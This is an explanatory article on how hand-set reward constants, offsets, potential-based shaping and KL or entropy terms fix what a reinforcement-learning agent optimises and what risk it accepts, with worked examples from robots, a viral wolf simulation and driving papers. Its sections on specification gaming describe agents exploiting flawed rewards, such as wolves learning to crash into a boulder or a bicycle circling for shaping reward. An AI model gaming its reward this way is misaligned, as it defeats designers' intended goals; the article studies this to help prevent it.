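# How hand-set reward magnitudes shape what a reinforcement-learning agent optimises, and why normalising rewards changes comparisons

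## What does a reward number tell a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated building, a board game or a conversation, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that led to higher totals. Engineers have trained game players, walking robots, driving systems and large language models this way. In much of this work, a person has to write the rule that produces the rewards and choose its constants, such as how many points to add for success and how many to subtract for a crash or for taking a long time.

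### A delivery robot

At each moment, a robot carrying parcels across an office building is in some *state*, which consists of its position, its speed and what its sensors register about nearby people and furniture. It chooses an *action*, such as moving forward or turning left, according to its *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The action brings the robot into a new state, and the robot receives a number called the reward, which is set by a rule called the *reward function*.

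One delivery attempt is an *episode*. It ends when the robot reaches its destination, hits something or runs out of time after 50 steps. The designer sets the rewards at +100 for arriving, −100 for crashing, 0 for running out of time and −1 for every step, including the last. The first three are *terminal rewards*, because they come only when an episode ends. The −1 is a *step reward*.

The delivery robot's reward constants are typical. *OpenSocInt* (2026), a simulator for training robots to move among people, uses the same constants multiplied by five: 500 for the goal, −500 for a collision and −5 per step. It also adds a term for heading towards the goal and another for keeping clear of people.

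The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Here are three episodes the robot might live through:

| Episode | Steps | Step rewards | Terminal reward | Return | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 20 | −20 | +100 | 80 | 64.4 |
| Crashes | 8 | −8 | −100 | −108 | −100.9 |
| Runs out of time | 50 | −50 | 0 | −50 | −39.5 |

The last column brings in a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The first reward counts in full, the second counts γ times its size, the third γ² times, and so on:

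G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the +100 that comes on the twentieth step is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 82.6, at the start of the episode. The twenty step rewards come to about −18.2, for a total of 64.4. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. Somebody has to choose γ as well as the rewards. The sums below omit discounting (γ = 1) to keep the arithmetic simple.

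The 0 for running out of time is a little misleading, because a robot that stands still for a whole episode still gets −50 in total from the penalty on each step. Other designers treat delay more harshly. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), which trains an inspection robot to find a position from which it can see its target, an episode that reaches the 100-step limit gets the same penalty as a collision.

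The outcome of an episode is uncertain, so the robot's objective is to maximise the *expected* return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onwards. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return.

Suppose the robot has two routes. The short one runs through a busy corridor and takes 20 steps, but one time in twenty it ends in a crash after 8 steps. The long way round takes 35 steps and never ends in a crash. The short route is worth

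0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−108) = 70.6

and the long route is worth 100 − 35 = 65. If these are the only two policies available, the short route is optimal. A robot that learns its task perfectly will take it, and will run into something once in every twenty deliveries.

### A rough signal becomes an exact price

The designer may well not have wanted that. Perhaps they typed −100 because a crash is very bad and −100 looked like a very bad number. The agent receives only the number, and the learning algorithm adds and averages numbers, so a crash counts exactly as much as a hundred steps of delay and exactly cancels one arrival. If the designer had typed −1000, with the same building and the same opinion of crashes, the short route would be worth 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−1008) = 25.6, and the long way round would be worth much more.

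These implied trade-offs can differ tenfold between published reward functions. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), which trains robots to navigate towards a goal point, gives +2000 for reaching the goal and −200 for a collision, so one arrival offsets ten collisions. In *OpenSocInt*, one arrival offsets only one collision. Both reward functions contain other terms, which complicates the comparison, but it would be surprising if the two teams differed that much in how seriously they take a collision.

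Some designers do give reasons for their constants. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a small two-legged robot that learns to walk through a maze. It earns +100 at the goal and 50 times its progress along the route, and it loses 0.5 at each time step when it touches a wall. The designers call the wall penalty "deliberately moderate" because a stronger one would make the robot avoid walls altogether and never learn to pass through gaps, while a weaker one would let it slide along the walls. These are sensible reasons for a penalty of roughly this size, but they don't explain why it should be 0.5 rather than 0.4 or 0.7. The exact value still affects what the robot optimises. At 0.5, each time step of wall contact cancels the reward for an advance of 0.01 on the progress measure, and 200 such steps cancel the goal bonus.

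A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward function as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent instead treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. The agent then infers what the true objective might be and plans cautiously in new kinds of situations.

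### The reward hypothesis

All this assumes that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, named this assumption the *reward hypothesis*.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) showed that, on their formalisation, the hypothesis holds if and only if a designer's preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles over them, satisfy five axioms. The designer must be able to compare any two options (completeness) and never rank options in a circle (transitivity). The ranking of two options must stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third (independence). For any three options, some gamble between the best and worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). Finally, putting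 the same step in front of two futures must only multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the step (temporal γ-indifference).

For the delivery robot, continuity requires some probability of a crash at which the designer would be indifferent between a fast, risky delivery and a slow, safe one. A designer who would not accept any risk of a crash for speed violates the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that without continuity, but with the other four axioms, the reward generally has to be a ranked list of numbers, in which a later entry matters only when the earlier ones tie.

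The theorem also depends on assumptions outside the axioms. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) highlights two of them, which connect preferences between policies to preferences between the outcomes those policies produce. A more practical limit for someone choosing constants is that the theorem guarantees only that *some* reward function matches coherent preferences, not that +100, −100 and −1 are that function. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds rewards from preferences, but it needs those preferences as input, and a designer who enters −100 for "very bad" has usually not worked out which gambles would break even.

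### Wanted, optimal and learned behaviour

What the designer wants, what the reward numbers make optimal, and what a particular algorithm learns from them are easily confused, but in the delivery example all three can differ. The designer wants parcels to arrive without anybody being hit, and would send the robot the long way round. Under the reward numbers, the short route is optimal. The algorithm may find neither route. If nearly all of the robot's early attempts end in crashes, at around −108 each, then standing still until time runs out, at −50, is an improvement. A robot that settles into standing still may never arrive often enough to learn that arriving is worth 80.

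The behaviour that maximises an agent's reward can differ from the behaviour its designer wants. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes this as a gap between the ideal specification, which the designer intended, and the design specification, which the designer implemented. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the *true reward*, which represents the designer's preferences, from the *proxy reward*, which the agent optimises. The proxy only approximates those preferences because they are hard to write down exactly.

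A bad approximation is harmful because it ranks policies in the wrong order. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that any performance measure ranks policies, and that a different measure generally gives a different ranking and a different best policy. Even a perfect optimiser can therefore choose a poor policy if its measure is bad. One common measure is the *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. The long way round has a higher success rate than the short route (100% against 95%), but the short route has the higher expected return. The success rate is unlikely to be the designer's true reward either, since it counts a crash and a time-out as equally bad and ignores how long a delivery takes.

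*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). It is also called *reward hacking*, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, trace many such behaviours to the tension between a designer's implicit goals, such as a tidy house with everything in its place, and the explicit objective, such as minimising visible clutter.

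Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault in these cases to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may never find the policy that a bad reward function favours. A delivery robot that failed to discover the short route would look careful, and its designer would have no reason to reconsider the −100.

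Most current systems use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy or estimates the values. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy. A designer can therefore specify the reward correctly and still not get the intended behaviour.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the task was to steer the end of a simulated robot arm to a goal without passing through pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the baseline policy, which lacked the extra safety term under study, collapsed during training to a collision rate of 100%. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to learn, and changed the task so that the arm could pass through a pillar and continue, with a penalty of 0.2 for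 each step inside it. Their interpretation is plausible, but the collision rate alone cannot establish it. Each step also carried a penalty of 0.05, and a collision that ended the episode stopped those penalties, so the reward values could have made an early collision attractive. To separate the two explanations, one has to work out which behaviour the reward function makes optimal, independently of what any training run produced.

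Researchers disagree about how far to keep those questions apart when they design a reward. *RDA* (2026), which presents an automated system for writing reward functions, defines the designer's problem as finding the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I)

Here I is the instruction that describes the intended behaviour, E is the environment, L is the learning algorithm, and S scores how well the learned policy fits the instruction. The formula does not include the optimal policy, so the best reward function is the one from which L learns the right behaviour. Knox and colleagues instead evaluate a reward function independently of the algorithm that will optimise it. Scoring the learned policy suits an engineer's short-term needs, but a reward function may pass only because one algorithm fails to exploit it, and it will then stop working when somebody switches to a better algorithm.

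The same distinction explains why an engineer might change every reward without meaning to change the task. *D3DWA* (2026), a system that learns to adjust a mobile robot's path planner as it drives, uses an earlier system's reward function with every number divided by 100. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged but keeps the learning targets within a range that the neural network can track.

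## Which changes to the numbers leave the best behaviour the same?

Dividing every reward by 100, as *D3DWA* does, cannot change which policy is best. To see why, multiply every reward by some positive number c. The return of an episode becomes

cr₁ + γcr₂ + γ²cr₃ + … = c(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = cG

so every policy's expected return is also c times what it was. If one policy had a higher expected return than another before the change, it still has. With all rewards multiplied by five, the delivery robot's short route is worth 353 instead of 70.6 and the long route 325 instead of 65, and the short route is still optimal. The multiplier does have to be positive. Zero would make all policies equally good, and a negative number would make the worst policy the best.

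### Adding a constant to every step

Now suppose the designer adds the same number b to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, every policy collects the extra b forever, and with a discount factor below 1 this comes to

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

The total extra reward is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. The same holds if every episode lasts exactly T steps, where the extra reward without discounting is bT. A heating controller that runs continuously therefore has the same best policy whether it receives −1 for each uncomfortable minute or +1 for each comfortable one.

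The length of the delivery robot's episodes varies and depends partly on the robot's actions. The extra reward is b times the number of steps, so it differs between policies. The table below shows how the expected return changes when only the step reward changes, for the two routes, for standing still for 50 steps, and for driving straight into an obstacle, which ends the episode after 8 steps.

| Step reward | Short route | Long route | Standing still | Deliberate crash | Best of the four |
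|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | 225.8 | 345 | 350 | −44 | Standing still |
| −0.5 | 80.3 | 82.5 | −25 | −104 | Long route |
| −1 | 70.6 | 65 | −50 | −108 | Short route |
| −3 | 31.8 | −5 | −150 | −124 | Short route |
| −17 | −239.8 | −495 | −850 | −236 | Deliberate crash |

Negative step rewards favour policies that end the episode early, and positive ones favour policies that prolong it. Even a small change from −1 to −0.5 makes the long, safe route optimal, with the switch at about −0.64. At −17, the step penalties are so large that even a successful delivery earns less total reward than an immediate crash.

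With a positive step reward, the robot can do better than any policy in the table by waiting near the destination and arriving just before time runs out. At +1 per step, taking the long route directly earns 135, but waiting and arriving on step 49 earns 149. Without a time limit, the robot might never arrive. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns +2 per step forever earns 200 in total, while one that arrives on its next step earns 102.

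Either incentive can be useful, depending on the task. In the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, designers often give the agent +1 for every step the pole stays up, because the aim is a long episode. A time penalty is sensible when success is the only quick way to finish, but risky when failure also ends the episode.

### The wolf and the boulder

In the table's row for −3, the short route is still the best policy, but standing still is now worse than crashing. A robot that has not yet learned to deliver anything would therefore do better to crash as soon as it can.

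Something similar seems to have happened in a simulation that went viral on the Chinese web. According to the ChinAI newsletter issue *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, each wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder and lost 0.1 for each second it took. Over 20,000 training iterations, the wolves got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into a boulder and die instead.

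These constants are not well sourced, because the newsletter relies on a translated press article rather than a technical write-up and gives neither the time limit nor the discount factor. They do explain the behaviour, however. Without discounting, a wolf that hits the boulder straight away scores −1, and a wolf that chases sheep for T seconds without catching one scores −0.1T, so the boulder is better once a failed chase lasts more than 10 seconds. A 30-second chase that succeeds with probability p is worth 10p − 3 on average, so hitting the boulder straight away is better when p is below 0.2.

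A wolf that reliably catches a sheep in 30 seconds, however, earns 7, and a certain catch is worth more than hitting the boulder as long as it takes less than 110 seconds. So hunting was the optimal policy unless the sheep were extremely hard to catch, and hitting the boulder was best only for a wolf that could not hunt. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed the small number of training iterations, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep with more training, which fits this analysis. An observer who saw only the failures could not distinguish the wolf from a delivery robot that loses 17 per step, but more training would not help the robot, because crashing is optimal for it.

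Instead of training for longer, the designers could also have fixed this by removing the time penalty. A failed chase would then have carried no penalty, while the boulder would still have carried a penalty of 1, so even an agent with no chance of a catch would have gained nothing by ending the episode. A discount factor below 1 would still have made an early catch worth more than a late one.

Researchers who learn a reward function from human judgements also have to choose an offset. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) ask people which of two simulated aircraft flights they prefer, and estimate a return for each flight from the answers. Their model predicts each preference from the difference between two returns, so adding 50 to every return would fit the answers equally well. They set either the lowest or the highest return to zero, which gives all the returns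 the same sign, and report that this helps the agent learn. They then spread the returns over individual time steps. If the agent can affect the length of an episode, positive rewards would encourage it to prolong the episode and negative rewards would encourage it to finish early.

### Why a third reward value matters

In some tasks, the sizes of the rewards have no effect on the best policy. Mark Humphrys considered an agent that receives a reward r when some good event happens and a reward s when it does not. He proved that the optimal policy is the same for all values of r and s, as long as r is larger than s. An agent with rewards of 10 and 9 should behave the same as one with rewards of 10 and 0.

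For a task that never ends, the proof is short. Let C be the expected number of steps on which the good event happens under some policy, with later steps discounted. All steps together count for K = 1/(1 − γ), so the steps without the good event count for K − C. The value of the policy is

rC + s(K − C) = sK + (r − s)C

The term sK is the same for every policy, and r − s is positive, so the best policy is the one that makes C largest. Humphrys suggests thinking of the agent as one with rewards r − s and 0 that also receives a bonus of s at every step, whatever it does.

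The sizes of the rewards still matter when several agents compete. In W-learning, the method Humphrys was studying, agents with different goals compete to choose the next action, and an agent's strength depends on the difference between its two rewards. An agent with rewards of 8 and 5 is stronger than one with 2 and 0, which is stronger than one with 10 and 9, although all three would behave the same on their own.

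The theorem fails as soon as there is a third reward value. Let m be the reward for a middling event that happens on M discounted steps. The value of a policy is now

sK + (r − s)(C + θM), where θ = (m − s)/(r − s)

θ measures how far m lies along the way from s to r, and it determines how many middling events make up for one good event. Suppose one policy always produces the middling event and another alternates between the good and bad events. With rewards of 10 for good and 0 for bad, alternating earns about 5 per step. The steady policy is better if m = 6 and worse if m = 4, although the three events are in the same order either way.

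In tasks that end, an agent with rewards r and s has a third reward value, because an episode that has ended can be treated as continuing forever in a final state where every reward is 0. Suppose an agent can quit whenever it likes and the good event happens on 30% of steps. With rewards of 10 for the good event and 9 otherwise, it averages 9.3 per step and should never quit. With rewards of 1 and −1, it averages −0.4 and should quit at once. The two pairs are equivalent under Humphrys's theorem, but that equivalence fails here because the agent can quit. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also changes an episodic task, because it shifts r and s but leaves the reward after termination at 0.

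If s is 0, there are again only two reward values. When success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the designer can replace the 1 with any positive number without changing the optimal policy. Magnitude starts to matter when the designer adds a second non-zero reward, such as a crash penalty.

A *positive affine transformation* multiplies every value by the same positive number and then adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Applying one to the returns of all possible episodes never changes which policy is best. It changes the returns and the differences between them, but not the ratios of those differences. The delivery robot's three example episodes have returns of 80 for arriving, −50 for running out of time and −108 for crashing. The gaps between successive returns are 130 and 58, a ratio of about 2.24. Doubling the returns and adding 1000 doubles both gaps,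 so their ratio stays the same.

The best behaviour depends on these ratios between the rewards, not on their overall size. The delivery robot's constants have the same ratios as those in *OpenSocInt*, which are five times as large. Researchers often convert reward functions to a canonical form before comparing them, to remove irrelevant differences like this one.

### Potential-based shaping

A robot that gets no reward until it reaches its goal may wander for a long time before it has anything to learn from. Designers often add *shaping rewards*, extra rewards for promising behaviour such as moving towards the goal. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving and judged that 13 used shaping rewards. Some of these rewards encouraged a car to stay near the centre of its lane or not to change lanes, even though a good driver changes lanes to keep clear of somebody behaving unpredictably.

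Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which an added reward changes the best behaviour. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100, and each move earns −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. In an experiment reported in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

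The solution is to take back for a move away from the goal exactly what the designer paid for the move towards it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

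In Klassen's example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward adds 3 to the reward and a move back subtracts 3, so going forward and back again still gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added these amounts.

The proof that this never changes the best policy consists of adding up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

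(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so if Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes and leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this term because it is already in s₀ when it chooses its first action. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual moves around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

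In a task that ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on where the agent finishes. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that this makes optimising the shaped return different from optimising the original one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) attributes the problem to the agent's ability to affect its final state. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

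The delivery robot shows why this condition matters. Suppose its destination is 20 metres away, it covers one metre per step, and its potential is −10 for each metre left to go. Without discounting, an arrival gains 200 from shaping, a crash after 8 steps gains 80, and standing still gains nothing. The crash now has a return of −28 instead of −108, which puts it ahead of standing still at −50. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, all three outcomes gain 200, so their order is the same as without shaping. The step into the crash then earns a shaping reward of 130, but this doesn't favour crashing, because the robot that stands still gets 200 on its last step and the total from shaping is the same.

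The same formula can be used to design a step penalty that doesn't change the ranking of policies. If every ordinary state has a potential of 100, every terminal state has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.99, then F is −1 on each ordinary step and −100 on the last. A designer can therefore subtract 1 at every step without changing the ranking, but only by subtracting a further 99 at the end of every episode, including the successful ones, which ordinary step penalties don't do.

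Klassen shows that potential-based shaping lowers the value of every policy in a state s by exactly Φ(s), so any policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped rewards, not just the best one, is also nearly optimal for the original rewards. This holds even if the potential is misleading. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. The potential may even change during training, as long as each shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the updated one for the state it enters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential throughout training.

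Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other change to the reward function, except positive scaling, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, though it may be harmless in others. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) explain that the converse relies on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, which later work weakened. They also credit Evan Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the main theorem.

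Some changes preserve the best policy in a particular task but reorder the others. Suppose the delivery robot's crash penalty is −1000, so that the long route is optimal. Raising the penalty to −5000 leaves the long route at 65, since it never leads to a crash, but lowers the short route from 25.6 to −174.4, which is worse than standing still. A perfect optimiser would still take the long route, but the change might reverse which of two imperfect robots scores better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the work of Ng and colleagues to characterise the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

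Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can affect how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several common algorithms, it has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. An agent that starts with estimates of zero and receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence need not carry over to neural networks. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a suitable constant to the potential can increase that benefit.

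Many designers use shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct shaping rewards. That may be a reasonable choice for an engineer who can watch the finished robot walk. But Knox and colleagues explain that such shaping can speed up learning and still lower the best performance the agent can reach. The designer sees the faster learning and may never discover what the agent could have achieved without the shaping.

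### Objectives with an entropy or KL term

Everything so far assumes that the agent maximises expected return and nothing else. Language-model training often adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, use such a penalty when they train a language model to predict what online shoppers will do next. For a model that gives a single answer y to a prompt, the objective is

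J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy under training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that π produces. It is zero when π gives each answer the same probability as π_ref does, and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy no longer gives the highest-scoring answer every time. It is

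π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so J is highest when π equals π*.

Humphrys's two agents, with rewards of 10 and 9 or 10 and 0, now behave differently. If β = 1 and two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time with rewards of 10 and 9, and 99.995% of the time with rewards of 10 and 0. A gap of Δ between two rewards multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(Δ/β), so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

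Adding a constant to the reward for every answer still leaves the best policy the same, because it raises J by the same amount for every policy. Potential-based shaping remains safe for the same reason. Of these changes, only rescaling the reward now matters, because the designer has to weigh the reward against something measured in different units.

*Shop-R1* gives a reward of 0.3 for predicting the right type of action, and more for details such as the button's name. Zhang and colleagues call their reward weights "normalization constants" that balance the parts of the reward, but under their objective the weights also determine how far the trained model departs from the reference. Other things being equal, a reward of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the right action type by 1.35 if β = 1 and by 20 if β = 0.1. Some training methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), normalise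 the rewards before each update, which largely removes this dependence on their original scale.

An entropy bonus works much the same way. Designers use it to keep an agent exploring, by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. For a single choice, the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that picks every action equally often, so the best policy is proportional to exp(R/β).

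Over many steps, the bonus also acts as a positive step reward. With four possible actions and β = 1, choosing at random earns a bonus of log 4, or about 1.39, at every step. If the delivery robot wanders at random for 50 steps in open space where it cannot hit anything, its total is 19.3, below the 65 it gets for following the long route without randomness. If the designer divides the rewards by 100 and leaves β alone, the total for the long route falls to 0.65 and the total for wandering rises to 68.8.

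## How do rewards for success and failure fix the risk an agent will accept?

Suppose a self-driving car earns +10 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but the car has to choose between staying parked and a trip that might end in a crash. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers a trip that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so an agent that maximises expected return would take the trip rather than stay parked, even though hardly anyone would ride in a car with that crash rate.

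To find where the choice flips, call failure A, the safe default B and success C, and write G for the return of each. If the gamble succeeds with probability p, it is worth exactly as much as the default when

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

This value of p is the *indifference point*. The agent should act if success is more likely than this, and keep to the default if it is less likely. For the car, the indifference point is 50/60, or 5/6, so it should set out whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 6.

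The formula divides one difference between returns by another, so a positive affine transformation of the returns doesn't change the result. For the same reason, the crash penalty alone doesn't determine how cautious an agent will be. With −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, the indifference point is 50/51 if the success reward is 1, and 1/3 if it is 100.

The risk an agent will accept also depends on its best alternative. The delivery robot gets 80 for arriving by the short route, −108 for crashing and −50 for standing still until time runs out. If standing still is its only alternative, its indifference point is a success probability of 58/188, or about 0.31, so it should set off even if it crashes on two attempts out of three. If it can also take the long route, worth 65, the indifference point rises to 173/188, or about 0.92, and the robot should accept a crash risk of only up to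 8% on the short route. The actual risk is 5%, so the short route is optimal.

### From a tolerated risk to a penalty

A designer can also run this calculation backwards, starting from the risk. Let the default be worth 0, success S and failure −P, and let q be the highest probability of failure that the designer would tolerate. At the indifference point, (1 − q)S = qP, so

P/S = (1 − q)/q

Suppose success earns 10. For the agent to accept a risk of up to one failure in 10, the designer must set the penalty at 90, which is 9 times the success reward. To lower that limit to one failure in 10,000, the penalty must be 99,990, or 9,999 times the success reward. A designer who enters −100 because a crash is very bad has set the limit at one crash in 11 trips.

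For small risks the ratio is close to 1/q, so each tenfold cut in the tolerated risk requires a penalty roughly ten times as large. No finite penalty reduces the tolerated risk to zero, which matters to designers who want to exclude an outcome altogether.

If the default is worth something other than 0, the same ratio applies to the distances from the default:

(G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(B)) = (1 − q)/q

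The numerator is how much worse failure is than the default, and the denominator is how much better success is.

The risk q applies to each gamble separately. A robot that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk on each of 10,000 trips has a 63% chance of crashing at least once. A designer who starts from a tolerable number of crashes per year must divide that number by the number of trips per year to get q.

### Nine reward functions for driving

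Knox and colleagues applied this test to papers from their review of autonomous driving. The review covered 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving in the top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They picked 10 for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the 10, which left nine reward functions to test.

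For each of the nine, they estimated the return in three cases: the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, it stays parked, or it arrives. They assumed that the car incurs no avoidable penalties while driving well, and that the trip is 1 km long unless a paper gave better information.

The table shows their estimates for five of the nine. CARLA is a driving simulator that came with its own reward function, CIRL combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and LeTS-Drive steers a car through crowds. Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a car to choose manoeuvres for a separate motion planner to carry out, and Isele and colleagues (2018) trained one to cross intersections.

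| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | none |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.835 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 0.962 |

Seven of the nine reward functions, including the first three in the table, give a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. They have no indifference point, because even a car that is certain to crash halfway should set off.

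In most of these cases, the reward for making progress is much larger than the penalty for crashing. CARLA's reward function gives 1 for every metre of progress, so the car has gained 500 by the halfway mark. Crashing there subtracts only about 2, almost all of it for leaving the lane. CIRL's subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle, but a car travelling at 60 km/h gains 60 every tenth of a second, so less than 0.2 seconds of driving offsets the penalty. Wang and colleagues' reward function penalises a car for every second it spends below the desired speed, so a parked car ends up thousands of points behind one that has crashed.

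One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. The other six were meant for driving. The estimates are rough, but the gaps between crashing and parking are mostly in the hundreds or thousands, so different assumptions about speed or distance probably wouldn't reverse them.

Isele and colleagues' reward function ranks the three drives correctly. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and waiting out the time limit takes 20, which gives the returns in the table. The car should cross whenever its chance of crashing is below about one in six, which is close to the threshold for the car with rewards of +10, 0 and −50.

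Knox and colleagues did not discount any of these returns, although nearly all the papers used a discount factor in training. They argue that the undiscounted return is the right objective for a task that ends, and that researchers discount mainly to help the algorithm learn. The choice makes little difference for the intersection, where applying Isele and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 at every step would raise the indifference point from 0.835 to about 0.87.

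LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine reward functions. Its collision penalty is 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second, which is 2,326 at the system's average speed. The paper's appendix lists the return for a crash as −515.71, which omits the speed term, but its indifference point matches a return of −2,342. Even under this reward function, the car should drive if it crashes on fewer than about one in 26 trips of 40 metres.

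A penalty of 2,326 produces so little caution because success is only about 89 points better than staying parked, and most of that difference comes from the 120 points that a parked car loses in two minutes. Knox and colleagues treat the two-minute limit as the end of the task, although the original system does not. If a parked car lost no points, even a successful trip, at −31.4, would be worse than staying parked, and the car should never move. If the car kept losing a point per second for 40 minutes, waiting would be worse than crashing. The strictest of the nine results therefore also depends most on an assumption about the default, staying parked.

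To compare these thresholds with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into distances. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens after half a trip, so the distance per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

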